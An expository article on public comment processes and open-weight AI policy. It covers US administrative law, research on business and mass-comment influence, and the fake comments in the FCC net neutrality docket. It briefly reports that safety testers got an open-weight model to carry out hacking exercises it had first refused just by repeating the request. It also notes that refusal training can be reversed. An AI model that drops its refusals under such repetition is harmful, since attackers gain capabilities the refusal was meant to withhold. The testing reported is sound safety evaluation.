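# How public comment processes shape decisions on open-weight AI models

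## Open weights, dockets and the kinds of public comment

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. Public comment is a much older practice in which a government agency announces a question or a plan, gives people some weeks to respond in writing, and files the responses. In the 2020s, officials in the United States and the European Union began using public comment to help decide what to do about open-weight models, and received hundreds or thousands of responses. Some people who study the process think these responses give officials technical evidence they would otherwise lack, while others think they mainly show which organised interests care about the issue. Judging between these views takes some knowledge of what publishing weights does and what the law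 requires an agency to do with a comment.

### What publishing the weights does

In February 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, asked the public about open weights. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued the previous October, had directed NTIA to study "dual-use foundation models", meaning large general models, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. NTIA's notice, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), followed the order in defining weights as numerical parameters that help determine a model's output in response to its inputs. A chatbot turns a user's question into numbers, combines them with billions of weights, and turns the result back into words. The developer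 of a closed model does this on its own machines and sells access to the answers. Once a developer publishes the weights, anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The developer may still keep the training data and code private, and NTIA described openness as a gradient from fully closed to fully open.

Release also ends the developer's control. A company that serves a closed model can watch for misuse, filter dangerous requests, ban accounts, patch weaknesses or withdraw the model. These measures all depend on controlling access, as the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), so the developer permanently loses them on release. Refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests, survives release, but people who hold the weights can often reverse it easily. When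 DeepSeek V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, refused some of the hacking exercises that AISI's testers gave it, they repeated the request a few times and it complied. Nobody can recall downloaded copies either, so if a government decides against restrictions and later changes its mind, the new restrictions will not reach those copies.

The case for release rests largely on who gets to use the technology. Small firms and universities can adapt a downloaded model to their own work without sending their data to a large developer, and no supplier can alter or retire the model they depend on. NTIA's notice also listed competition and outside scrutiny as benefits, and some safety research requires access to the weights. Open models are also cheap. On hacking exercises that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $12.50 a task for Anthropic's closed Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.28 for DeepSeek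 V4-Pro. Defenders can use open models too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* (2026) reports that the model-sharing company Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Hedlin (2026) makes a strategic argument in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that if American developers abandon open releases, Chinese models will spread anyway and the United States will lose its chance to build better safeguards into the models the world downloads.

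Opponents reply that criminals also benefit from a cheap, private and adaptable model. The research group Epoch AI, in its running list of findings on *Open-weight models*, reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn Firefox security fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks on six releases of the browser, for roughly $1,000 each. Papadatos, arguing the sceptics' side in The Next Web, adds that attackers adjust faster than their targets, since a ransomware crew can change tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Much of the argument is therefore about marginal risk, the risk that a released model adds beyond what closed models, web search and other existing tools already allow. NTIA asked commenters to make that comparison.

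### Where open-weight models stand in late 2026

Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, including all four families on Hedlin's list (GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen). Companies give such models away partly for commercial reasons. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi, had to stop taking new subscribers three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026 because demand had overwhelmed its computers. Krywko (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that publishing the weights lets other organisations host the model on their own computers.

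*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, measures in days how far open models trail closed ones. Raschka took each open model's score on a general capability index and found the first day a publicly available closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi was 64 days behind when its weights were released a month earlier, close to the 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, so the general gap at launch has not shrunk steadily. Raschka warns that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, in which case the gap to the best existing models is longer.

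Much of the worry about misuse concerns cybersecurity, where open models trail closed ones by more. AISI found in July 2026 that the best open models performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier, down from a lag of six to ten months for most of 2025. Epoch AI estimated a lag of six to seven months in October, but it used different tests, so the two results do not show the gap widening again. If an agency takes half a year to get from its notice to its report, a comment about what open models cannot yet do may be out of date before the report appears.

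### How a US agency takes comments

American agencies keep a docket for each consultation, a public file of the agency's notice, the comments and related documents. Most dockets are on regulations.gov. How much attention an agency must legally give a comment depends on what the agency was doing when it asked for comments.

An agency must normally propose a binding rule before adopting it. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act requires the agency to give notice, let interested persons submit "written data, views, or arguments", consider what they send, and include in the rules it adopts a "concise general statement of their basis and purpose". Lawyers call this notice-and-comment rulemaking. The text does not require the agency to respond to comments. Courts added that requirement, at first by treating an unanswered objection as evidence that a rule was arbitrary. In 2015 the Supreme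 Court described responding as part of the procedure itself, writing in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Ass'n* that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". In *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, the law professor Ronald Levin (2025) calls that sentence a dictum, a remark not needed to decide the case, but observes that appeals courts have relied on it ever since without hesitation.

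Agencies must respond to "significant" comments, usually defined as those that are relevant and would require a change in the rule if accepted. They may pass over comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long filing. Judges still disagree about particular cases. Levin describes a tax regulation on which one appeals court held that the Treasury had not adequately answered a land conservancy's warning, while another held that the same comment was too vague to need an answer. A commenter whom the agency ignored probably cannot sue over the silence alone, but someone whom the rule concretely harms can sue and cite the silence, even if a stranger raised the objection.

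An agency may skip the proposal if it finds good cause, usually urgency. It issues an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately, and then invites comments, with a replacement expected to follow. Levin argues that courts should enforce the duty to respond when the agency issues the replacement, as they would for any other rule. Often the agency never issues one, so the duty to respond never takes effect. Officials may also be less willing to rethink a rule already in force, so some appeals courts have refused to let later comments make up for skipping the proposal without good cause. The Supreme Court was more lenient in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020), where it held that the agencies had taken every step the Act requires, though in an unusual order.

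A request for comment, also called a request for information, proposes no binding rule, and the agency has no duty to respond to the comments. Section 553 ties the agency's explanation to "the rules adopted", and the Supreme Court stated the duty to respond while describing how agencies make such rules. If no rule follows, the agency doesn't have to write a statement of basis and purpose, and a court has no rule to strike down over an unanswered objection. NTIA's 2024 notice was a request of this kind, and NTIA committed only to using the responses in a report to the president. Draft guidance is similar, since section 553 exempts general statements of policy from its notice requirement, and agencies that invite comments on guidance usually do so by choice. The Act also exempts anything that involves a military or foreign affairs function, which matters for export controls.

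### Knowledge or interests

The more hopeful account of the comment process treats comments as a source of knowledge. Levin draws on the legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg, who wrote in 2012 that decision-makers routinely "start the day with incomplete information" and that a range of outside views helps them past it. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of 115 former Environmental Protection Agency regulators, who valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations. Open weights seem well suited to this kind of comment. NTIA asked in 2024 how long it takes for an open model to match a newly deployed closed one, and people outside government were well placed to answer. Raschka, AISI and Epoch AI now measure that interval.

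Public dockets are badly suited to collecting some of the evidence about AI that officials most lack. NTIA told commenters to leave out proprietary information because it would generally post whatever they sent. A laboratory with unpublished results on what its models can do could therefore submit them through the docket only by disclosing them to everyone, including its competitors.

The rival account treats comments as a record of organised interests. Weinberg accepted much of it, noting that officials attend most closely to industry and other experienced participants. The legal scholar Wendy Wagner used the term "information capture" for one version of the problem, in which a well-funded group gains influence through the volume and complexity of what it submits. The duty to respond may encourage this. The Environmental Data and Governance Initiative, in *What Happens to a Public Comment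 After It Is Submitted*, notes that parties able to challenge a rule in court, such as industry and the large environmental groups, often write extensive comments, and an agency that fears a lawsuit has good reason to answer those first. A request for comment carries no threat of a lawsuit over an unanswered point, which removes one reason to favour parties that can sue, but also the main legal reason to answer anyone.

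A register of interests can still be useful. An essay published by the Center for Progressive Reform, a US think tank, argues that agencies settle questions of value as well as technical ones, and that comments that simply express a view are relevant to questions of value. Benchmarks cannot settle how much risk of misuse a society should accept in exchange for wider access to AI, which is surely a question of value.

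The two accounts are hard to separate because the parties with the most at stake often hold the best data, so a docket full of detailed industry submissions fits both. But the knowledge account predicts that an agency will change its position when an obscure commenter supplies good evidence, while the interest account predicts that it will do so when a powerful commenter supplies very little. Political scientists have looked for this kind of influence in federal rules, mainly from business commenters.

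### Four questions for any consultation

Four questions help show which account fits a particular consultation on open weights. The first is who commented, since officials cannot learn much about anyone else's view if only developers and their trade associations responded. The second is what evidence the commenters gave. Test results, legal arguments and statements of preference can all be relevant, but only some of them give officials new information. The third is uptake, meaning whether a comment had a traceable effect on the agency's text. The fourth, and the easiest to forget, is whether the decision that mattered was open to comment. An agency can consult extensively on a report while the government makes the binding choice elsewhere.

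Uptake needs the most care because an agency can do at least three things with a comment. It acknowledges a comment when it records receiving it, counts it in a total or thanks the sender. It cites a comment when it names it as the source of a point, whether it relies on the point or rejects it. It adopts a comment when it changes its text as the commenter asked and does so because of the comment. Only adoption, or a citation on which the agency bases a finding, counts as uptake.

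Love's study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, summarised by Tran and colleagues, found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies cite comments to build a record they can defend in court while keeping their own policy. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that federal agencies were quite responsive to commenters who wanted something clarified and less willing to make substantive changes.

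An agency can also adopt a comment without citing it because, as Levin notes, the preamble to a rule, where the agency explains itself, often does not identify who raised an issue. A text may also match a commenter's wishes only because the officials already agreed. With a proposed rule, readers can compare the draft with the final version and look for the comment that accounts for the difference. But a request for comment usually comes before any draft exists, which leaves nothing to compare, so for most such consultations the agency's own citations are the best available evidence of influence.

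## Whether business comments change federal rules

Since the 1990s, political scientists have compared agencies' proposed and final rules, mainly to find out whether businesses that comment get what they ask for. Early studies found little sign of a business advantage, but later ones with more data found a clear one. In recent clause-by-clause comparisons, researchers have had trouble tying changes to comments at all.

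### The first studies of business influence

The political scientist Marissa Golden's *Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998) examined who takes part in rulemaking and whom agencies heed, using written comments on eleven proposed rules from the Environmental Protection Agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration and the Department of Housing and Urban Development. Businesses wrote most of the comments on the environmental and road-safety rules, while the housing rules drew a more varied set of commenters. Golden did not find that submitting most of the comments gave businesses control over the final text. Nixon, Howard and DeWitt studied comments to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial markets regulator, in 2002. Tran and colleagues summarise both studies as finding little evidence that industry gains disproportionate influence by taking part.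 Golden's sample of eleven rules is small, though, so a modest bias would be hard to detect.

Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. They compared whether commenters broadly wanted more or less regulation with the direction in which the agency moved between proposal and final rule. Business commenters had an important influence on the content of final rules, while other commenters did not. This influence grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters. These results did much to establish the view that the comment process favours business, but they come from rules that averaged around 50 comments each, so few of the proposals can have attracted much public attention.

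*Assessing Inter-Institutional Attention to and Influence on Government Regulations* (Yackee, 2006), a related study of 40 rules and 1,444 comments, found that interest groups had less influence when Congress was watching the agency, but that attention from the president made no such difference. Trade associations may therefore have more influence on rules that Congress is not following.

Agreement among lobbyists also matters. *Lobbying Coalitions and Government Policy Change* (Nelson and Yackee, 2012) examines groups that lobby together. A coalition can pool its members' information and show officials that several organisations with different interests can accept the same rule. Tran and colleagues count this work among the studies showing that agencies respond to the number of comments as well as their content, and that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate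 influence. In *Influence and the Administrative Process* (2015), Haeder and Yackee found something similar at a later stage, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews an agency's draft. Across more than 1,500 rules, lobbying was associated with changes during the review. Change was more likely when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did.

### Lobbying before the proposal

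A study that starts with the published proposal misses whatever influenced the agency while writing it. In *Rulemaking in the Shade*, Wagner, Barnes and Peters (2011) therefore traced EPA's standards for toxic air pollutants from more than 100 major industries from their beginnings, looking for participation and influence at each stage. According to a review on the legal website Jotwell, they examined 90 rulemakings before the proposal, during the comment period and after the final rule. Their title alludes to law professor Peter Strauss's remark that candour and compromise are "more likely to flourish in the shade" than in full public view.

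They found that industry was in regular contact with EPA's staff before the agency proposed anything, while public interest groups were almost absent. Industry then submitted most of the formal comments, and most of the significant changes EPA made afterwards weakened the standards. If officials and companies have already discussed a rule for a year or more, a group that first sees the proposal in the public file is at a disadvantage, however good its comment is.

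EPA has a legitimate reason for some of this contact. The Clean Air Act ties these standards to what the better-performing plants in an industry already achieve, so EPA cannot write one without emissions and equipment data from the plants' owners. Counting meetings cannot show whether the agency is collecting facts or taking instructions. Costa, Desmarais and Hird later studied how comments affected EPA's use of science in the same family of standards, and also found that influence differed between types of commenter.

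### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wendy Wagner (2010) had already offered an explanation of how such an advantage could arise without bribes, favours or threats. In her account, the problem starts with two legal requirements. An agency must consider every significant comment, and a party that wants to challenge a rule in court must generally have raised its objection during the comment period. A company that expects to sue therefore has a strong reason to submit every objection it can think of, with supporting data, because it may be unable to raise an omitted objection later and adding another takes little effort.

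Congress and the courts have not required any screening of the information that flows into the system, so participants err on the side of sending too much. Wagner calls this "filter failure." Wagner's shorter version of the article (2011) adds that, ironically, judges developed some of the doctrines responsible in order to keep official decisions transparent.

The agency's staff then have to read the filings, and they spend most of their time on the longest and most technical ones. Other participants also have to read them if they want to reply. A public interest group with one engineer cannot check hundreds of pages of engineering data in 60 days, so it sends a general letter or stays out of the proceeding. As a result, the staff hear detailed criticism from only one side. They also know which side is able to sue, and the rule that is easiest to defend in court is one that makes concessions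 on that side's points. The company has gained influence, even if it did not plan this and said nothing false.

Libgober and Rashin's findings partly fit this account. They hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules and found that most were purely informational and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress. This suggests that commenters rely on information, but the same pattern would appear if officials simply learned from comments. The findings also don't show that the information was excessive or that it drove anyone else away. Moreover, Tran and colleagues found that businesses cite fewer sources in AI dockets than universities and civil society groups do.

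The political scientist Daniel Carpenter objects more generally, in the 2013 chapter *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, that a rule matching an industry's wishes does not prove that the industry captured the regulator. Officials may have judged that a looser standard served the public, or the law may have left them little choice. Carpenter asks anyone who alleges capture to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry, and that the industry acted deliberately and effectively enough to have caused the move. Most studies of comments supply some evidence on the last two points and none on the first. Yackee and Yackee's result is evidence of influence, but showing that the influence made the rules worse would take a separate argument.

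### Why influence is hard to measure

Even influence, the weaker claim, is difficult to establish. Suppose a workplace safety agency proposes that factories report serious accidents within 24 hours. The staff have already decided that 72 hours is enough, since their inspectors cannot act on reports any faster, but they propose 24 to leave room for a concession. A trade association asks for 72 hours, and the unions ask the agency to keep 24. The final rule gives factories 72 hours, and the agency's explanation cites the association's comment. A researcher who compares the proposed and final rules will see a 48-hour change in the direction business wanted, along with the citation. But the association had no influence, because the agency would have issued the same rule without its comment.

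Comparing a proposal with the final rule can also understate influence. Suppose the staff originally favoured 24 hours, but the association persuaded them to accept 72 at a meeting a year before the proposal. The proposal sets 72 hours, the association files a short supporting comment, and the final rule keeps the number. The researcher sees no change and records no influence, although the association moved the rule by 48 hours.

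In both cases the researcher needs to compare the final rule with the rule the agency would have issued without the commenter. Nobody can observe that second rule, so researchers use the proposal in its place. This works only if the proposal was what the agency really intended and nobody had lobbied for it beforehand. *Rulemaking in the Shade* gives reason to doubt that proposals are free of earlier lobbying. Shapiro raises the possibility that agencies propose more than they want so that they can appear responsive when they retreat. Shapiro found that agencies made changes on 42 percent of the issues that commenters raised about economically important rules, but it is impossible to say how many of those changes the agencies had already planned as concessions.

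Researchers can measure a comment's influence by whether the agency cites it, but this can be misleading. Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) found that about two-thirds of citations came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they then rejected, especially comments from well-resourced groups, so counting every citation as a success would overstate the influence of business in particular.

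Some of the more encouraging evidence has the same limitation. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examined whether the SEC's final rules cited comments from members of Congress on rules proposed between 2010 and 2022. The SEC was no more likely to cite committee chairs and majority-party members, who have the most power over an agency, than other members, but it was more likely to cite better comments. This is consistent with comments working by informing officials. However, citations show which comments the SEC thought worth answering, and leave open whether those comments changed a rule.

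Another approach is to ask the officials, as Topazian, McGinty and Hearne did in the 2024 survey that found a preference for data and technical recommendations. Former regulators know things about a rule's history that no docket contains. But they also have an obvious reason to remember their decisions as having followed the evidence, and a comment they say they valued may not have changed their minds. The survey is useful mainly as guidance on what commenters should send.

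### Comparing rules obligation by obligation

A long rule may contain hundreds of separate requirements, and an agency can tighten one while dropping another. For this reason, Leahey (2026), in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, argues against comparing whole documents and for tracking each command, a clause that states what a regulated person must, must not or may do.

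Fan and Yao (2026) apply this idea to EPA in *Who Gets Heeded?* They started from 786,197 comments that the agency received between 2010 and 2022 and chose 36 rulemakings with 70,075 analysable comments, favouring rulemakings that had drawn attention. GPT-5 helped to extract the obligations from the proposed and final rules and judged which comments addressed which obligation. The researchers checked samples by hand without seeing the model's answers, and mostly agreed with it. They identified 12,243 proposed obligations in 29 of the rulemakings. Commenters had addressed only 684 of them, or 5.6 percent.

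EPA revised 69.0 percent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed, against 51.5 percent of the others. Comparing obligations within the same rulemaking gives weaker evidence that EPA was responding to comments. The odds of revision were about one and a half times as high for the heavily discussed obligations, but the true odds could be anywhere from slightly lower to nearly three times as high. Part of the original gap probably arises because rules that attract many comments also change more overall. Most of EPA's revisions were to obligations that no commenter had mentioned, as far as the method could detect. Fan and Yao consider White House review, staff reconsideration, statutory deadlines and pressure from lawsuits more likely causes of most changes.

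Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation also made little difference to whether EPA revised it. EPA revised 62.3 percent of the obligations that at least one commenter opposed and 68.3 percent of those that at least one supported, a gap that could be due to chance. Some obligations had both supporters and opponents and so appear in both groups, which blurs the comparison, but if EPA had decided by the number of commenters on each side, a difference should still have been visible.

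Fan and Yao's study is weaker evidence on business influence than its size suggests. The government's bulk data leave out the name of the commenter's organisation, so Fan and Yao had to guess from each comment's title whether an organisation or an individual had sent it. By this method, organisations made up most of the commenters on 13 of the 15 obligations that EPA merely reworded, and on 57 of the 100 that it changed in substance. The apparent link between organisations and edits to the wording depends on how the guess is made. A stricter method leaves only 4 of 111 heavily discussed obligations with an organisational majority, which is too few to compare. The study also has limited coverage of comments sent as attachments. More than half of all the comments in the EPA collection consist only of an attached file, and the researchers recovered the text of 1,634 such files for their sample.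 Companies and trade associations often send their detailed arguments in this form, so the comments most likely to show business influence are among those the study covers least.

Researchers also disagree about how much rules change. Leahey's title gives the proportion of proposed obligations that survive as one-third. In Fan and Yao's data, about two-thirds of obligations came through unchanged or lightly edited. Some of the difference may come from how each study matches proposed obligations to final ones. Leahey compares grammatical structure, which can lose track of an obligation when the agency rewrites the sentence without changing what it requires. Fan and Yao's figures are also sensitive to their choices. They class 27.4 percent of obligations as substantially modified, but the share rises to 61.8 percent if they require an obligation to keep the same section number, since EPA often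 renumbers provisions that it keeps.

Fan and Yao conclude that inequality in rulemaking arises mostly before the agency responds, from differences in who has the resources to find the clause that matters and write a specific objection to it. Their data are consistent with this but don't prove it. Their conclusion agrees with *Rulemaking in the Shade* on one point, that a study of only how agencies treat the comments they receive will miss much of the advantage that organised groups have.

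### What to expect of a docket on open weights

If comments on open-weight models follow the same pattern as comments on these rules, companies and trade associations would probably write a large share of the detailed ones and have the most success with modest requests. In Shapiro's study, more than half of the requests for clearer language led to changes. A developer that asks an agency to clarify its definition of "widely available" weights would therefore probably do better than one that asks it to drop restrictions altogether. The agency will probably cite many more comments than it follows.

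Business influence ought to be weaker on open-weight models for two reasons. First, the studies find it strongest where business is united or alone, as it was when an industry faced a new pollution limit. Technology companies disagree about open weights, because some earn money by selling access to closed models and others gain when anyone can download a model and run it on rented computers. An agency therefore cannot side with the industry as a whole. Second, developers have less control over the data. EPA needs plant owners to report their emissions, but a university laboratory can test an open-weight model itself, and so check a developer's safety claims or submit its own measurements. Developers still know more than outsiders about models they have not released, which may matter a good deal if the question is how far ahead closed models are.

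Most consultations on open weights have proposed no binding rule, which changes the predictions in conflicting ways. Wagner describes information capture as starting with companies preparing for a lawsuit. Without a rule to sue over, they have less reason to overwhelm the agency with information, and small organisations may find it easier to keep up. A request for comment also comes early, at roughly the stage when EPA's staff were talking privately with industry about the air standards. Officials may not have made up their minds by then, and the request lets in people who would never have been at those meetings. Commenters also don't have to search a draft for the right clause, because the agency has asked its questions in plain terms. For these reasons, comments might count for more in a consultation than in a rulemaking.

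Officials can keep holding private meetings while the docket is open, and no court will require them to explain why they preferred what they heard there. The consultation may also have little effect on what the government does. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) lists rules about grants, loans and contracts among those that agencies may issue without public comment. A government could therefore do much to encourage or discourage open-weight models through its research grants and purchasing, regardless of the comments it received.

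Researchers will also have a harder time finding out which of these effects is stronger. Tran and colleagues could not test the influence of AI comments because many of the requests and proposals they studied had not led to a regulation. There is also usually no draft to show, even imperfectly, what the agency planned to do before it read the comments. The closest substitute is what officials had already published on the subject, such as speeches, earlier reports and the order that started the inquiry. If the final report repeats a position from those documents, a commenter who asked for the same thing has a weak claim to have caused it.

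## Mass comments and detailed comments

Most research on business influence concerns detailed comments, which argue from data, law or technical knowledge. In the most contested dockets, the great majority of submissions are mass comments, which are identical or nearly identical letters that organisations prompt their supporters to send. If the number of comments swayed officials, a group with a long mailing list could compete with a company that has lawyers and engineers. Studies of federal rules suggest that mass comments rarely influence the agency directly, although they may sometimes do so through politicians.

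### From template to docket

A campaign usually starts when an advocacy group writes a short letter about a proposed rule and asks its supporters to send it. Each supporter fills in a name and address, perhaps adds a sentence, and submits the letter to the agency. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) gives the example of handsoffSNAP, which urged people to write to the Department of Agriculture about a proposed rule on food stamps. A group may gain from its campaign whatever the agency decides, because the campaign brings in members and donations.

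Letters in mass comment campaigns tend to be brief. Balla, Beck and colleagues found in *Lost in the Flood?* that they averaged 227 words across 1,049 campaigns aimed at the Environmental Protection Agency. A campaign on mercury emissions by the progressive group MoveOn.org used two sentences asking for strict standards, and supporters who added their own words mostly told the agency to "do its job". A few letters are more substantial. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, circulated one on power-plant emissions that cited data and reports at length. Most campaigns are also smaller than the famous ones. Half of those in the study produced 285 letters or fewer, while a few very large ones raised the average to 8,083.

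The EPA makes mass comment campaigns easy to study because it labels them, posts one sample letter and records how many copies arrived. For other agencies, researchers have to find the duplicates themselves. In *Policy Influence*, the political scientist Judge-Lord first deletes from the comments every ten-word phrase that also appears in the proposed rule, since commenters often quote it. A comment that still shares a ten-word phrase with at least 99 others counts as a form letter, and one copy represents the whole group.

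Matching phrases fails when the sender changes the words. *Filtering Out the Bots* (Singel, 2018) describes how the data scientist Jeff Kao dealt with this in a docket of more than 22 million comments. Kao's software placed comments with similar meanings close together in a mathematical space and found about 150 clusters. One cluster contained 1.3 million comments that someone had produced by swapping synonyms in a single template. More than 800,000 comments belonged to no cluster, and Singel treats these as individually written.

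### How the EPA treated each kind

Balla and colleagues studied 22 rules that the EPA proposed and finished between 2012 and January 2017, each of which had drawn at least one mass comment campaign. To represent detailed comments, they randomly sampled 417 comments from companies and other organisations, up to 20 for each rule.

The researchers began with the long documents in which the EPA answers comments. The agency mentioned 81 percent of the campaigns and 79 percent of the organisations' comments at least once, so it was not ignoring the form letters. But it mentioned the average campaign three times and the average organisation's comment 14 times. It mentioned one electricity company's comment on wastewater 154 times. These counts are only a rough guide to how seriously the EPA took a comment, because a filing with forty objections needs more answers than a two-sentence letter. The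 researchers adjusted for length statistically and still found a large gap, but only 11 campaign letters ran to more than 1,000 words, so few resembled a technical filing.

For each rule, they also recorded whether the EPA had changed the number of businesses covered, the number of activities or substances regulated, the strictness of the limits, the deadlines, and the monitoring requirements. They then calculated how often the change went the way each commenter had asked. The average was 42 percent for organisations' comments and 26 percent for campaigns.

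Some of this difference comes from who sent the comments. Regulated companies and their associations sent 81 percent of the organisations' comments, while groups that wanted stricter rules ran 68 percent of the campaigns. When the researchers controlled for the commenter's side and the comment's length, the remaining advantage of detailed comments was small enough to be due to chance. Industry campaigns matched the final rule 39 percent of the time, compared with 16 percent for campaigns by environmental groups and their allies, even though President Obama's appointees ran the EPA throughout. The number of letters made no difference to the outcome.

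In 2015 the EPA used mass comments to defend a rule it had proposed and already wanted to adopt. Its administrator, Gina McCarthy, told the Senate that the agency had received over a million comments on the rule, which concerned which waters federal law protects, and that 87.1 percent supported it. Campaigns had generated about 90 percent of the comments. The final rule was in line with them, and this prominent case helps explain why people believe that mass comments sway agencies.

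Judge-Lord argues that comparing form letters with detailed comments is a mistake, because the same groups send both. On the waters rule, the Natural Resources Defense Council filed a 69-page technical comment for itself and five other organisations, while a coalition of 15 environmental groups gathered about 944,000 letters. The final rule gave the coalition part of what it wanted, including some protection for wetlands such as prairie potholes, but left the exemptions for ditches unchanged. If the letters helped, they did so by adding weight to the technical comment, and a study that scores the two separately will miss that effect. Such a study will also count one coalition's effort many times. The 1,049 campaigns on 22 rules average nearly 50 a rule, but Judge-Lord finds that rarely more than two or three coalitions campaign on any EPA rule.

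Judge-Lord therefore compared coalitions that ran campaigns with coalitions that did not, using 31 rules with campaigns and 45 without, from many agencies. Coders rated how far each final rule had moved towards what a coalition asked for, on a five-point scale. This fairer test still produced little evidence that campaigns help. Campaigns by public interest groups were associated with much worse results than campaigns by business. This does not show that the letters did harm, because an environmental group may campaign against a rule even when it expects to lose, to recruit members for the next fight, while a business has little reason to campaign unless it thinks it can win.

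### Influence through politicians

The number of comments may matter more to elected officials, who have to worry about voters. In the early 2000s the Federal Trade Commission proposed the "Do Not Call" rule against unwanted telemarketing, and its staff expected the industry's allies in Congress to kill it. Thousands of people, encouraged by consumer groups, wrote in support. Officials told Judge-Lord that the response "scared off" the members of Congress the industry was relying on, and the following year Congress wrote the agency's authority into law. Many campaigns try to produce this effect by collecting postcodes so they can forward letters to the signers' own representatives.

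The statistical evidence for this account is limited. Rules that drew more mass comments also drew more comments from members of Congress, but a controversial rule would attract both anyway. Judge-Lord reports in the abstract that coalitions succeed more often when they bring in more legislators. In the chapter's regression, however, each additional legislator is associated with a gain of about 0.01 points on the five-point scale, which is indistinguishable from zero. Legislators also sided disproportionately with business-led coalitions, which run few campaigns.

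Politicians can also quote the totals, as McCarthy did. New Zealand minister Brooke van Velden cited public feedback against a planned regulator of online content when she dropped the plan. RNZ (2024) reported that 18,978 of the 20,281 submissions were template letters, almost all from two campaigning groups. She may have wanted to drop the plan anyway, but the count gave her a public reason that one well-argued letter could not have.

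### The net neutrality docket

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, proposed to repeal its rules on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. It received more than 22 million comments, breaking the record of nearly four million set by the proposal for those rules.

Nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to the New York Attorney General's investigation. Arbel (2021), in *New York Attorney General*, reported that Broadband for America, a group whose members include AT&T and Comcast, spent $4.2 million on a campaign against the existing rules that generated more than 8.5 million of the fake comments, or about fifty cents a comment. A 19-year-old in California submitted more than 7.7 million supporting the rules, and the investigators could not trace another 1.6 million that also supported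 them. Slightly more of the fake comments therefore supported the rules than opposed them.

The broadband industry's campaign hired marketing companies to recruit supporters, often by placing requests for support beside offers of free trials and discounted films. Instead, the companies copied names and addresses they already held, and one used data stolen in a breach. Law & Crime's *The FCC Received 22 Million Comments* reports that one letter carried the name of a man who had died seven years earlier. Three of the companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in total. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband firms knew of the fraud, though the campaign's organisers had ignored warning signs.

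The same investigation uncovered internal documents that described the industry's aim as giving the FCC's chairman, Ajit Pai, "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. One executive, a former FCC chairman, wrote that Pai should be able to talk about how many comments supported his position. The campaign's organisers evidently expected the total to be useful in public argument, whatever the FCC did with the letters.

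Analysts disagreed about what the total showed because the answer depended on which comments they removed. In Kao's random sample of a thousand individually written comments, 99.7 percent opposed repeal. The Benton Institute's *FCC explains why public support for net neutrality won’t stop repeal* cites a study funded by the broadband industry that put the figure at 98.5 percent. But an opinion piece, Morning Consult's *Bots Lose, Real Americans Win With the Internet Policy Debate*, quoted a finding, also from industry-funded research, that 69.9 percent of comments favoured repeal after analysts removed fakes and unverifiable foreign submissions. That count still included form letters, many of which were fakes that nobody had yet identified.

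In January 2018, a month after voting for repeal, the FCC (2018) wrote to senators that it "does not make policy decisions merely by tallying the comments". It said it gave no comment extra weight because of who sent it, and had therefore never checked identities. Pai, who signed the letters, said the agency had neither relied on nor cited comments that merely declared support or opposition. People who found their names on fake comments could file a statement saying so.

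If the FCC gave no weight to comments that only declared a position, the fraud did not affect its decision, but neither did the genuine letters of that kind. Some individually written comments contained more. Singel quotes a resident of Lolo, Montana, who responded to a specific paragraph of the proposal on slowing traffic by describing a 1.5-megabit connection and no other available provider. This is relevant evidence about how much competition protects rural customers. The FCC received 22 million comments and did not sort them, so outsiders could not easily check whether anyone there had read this one.

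The number of comments may have had more influence in 2014, when the FCC proposed letting internet providers charge for faster service and then changed course after widespread opposition. Balla and colleagues cite researchers who think the agency gave way to the campaigns. By 2017 the FCC's leaders were Republicans who wanted the net neutrality rules gone, and they repealed them despite receiving even more comments. The contrast fits the idea that officials use public support when it favors something they are willing to do.

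### Comments that language models write

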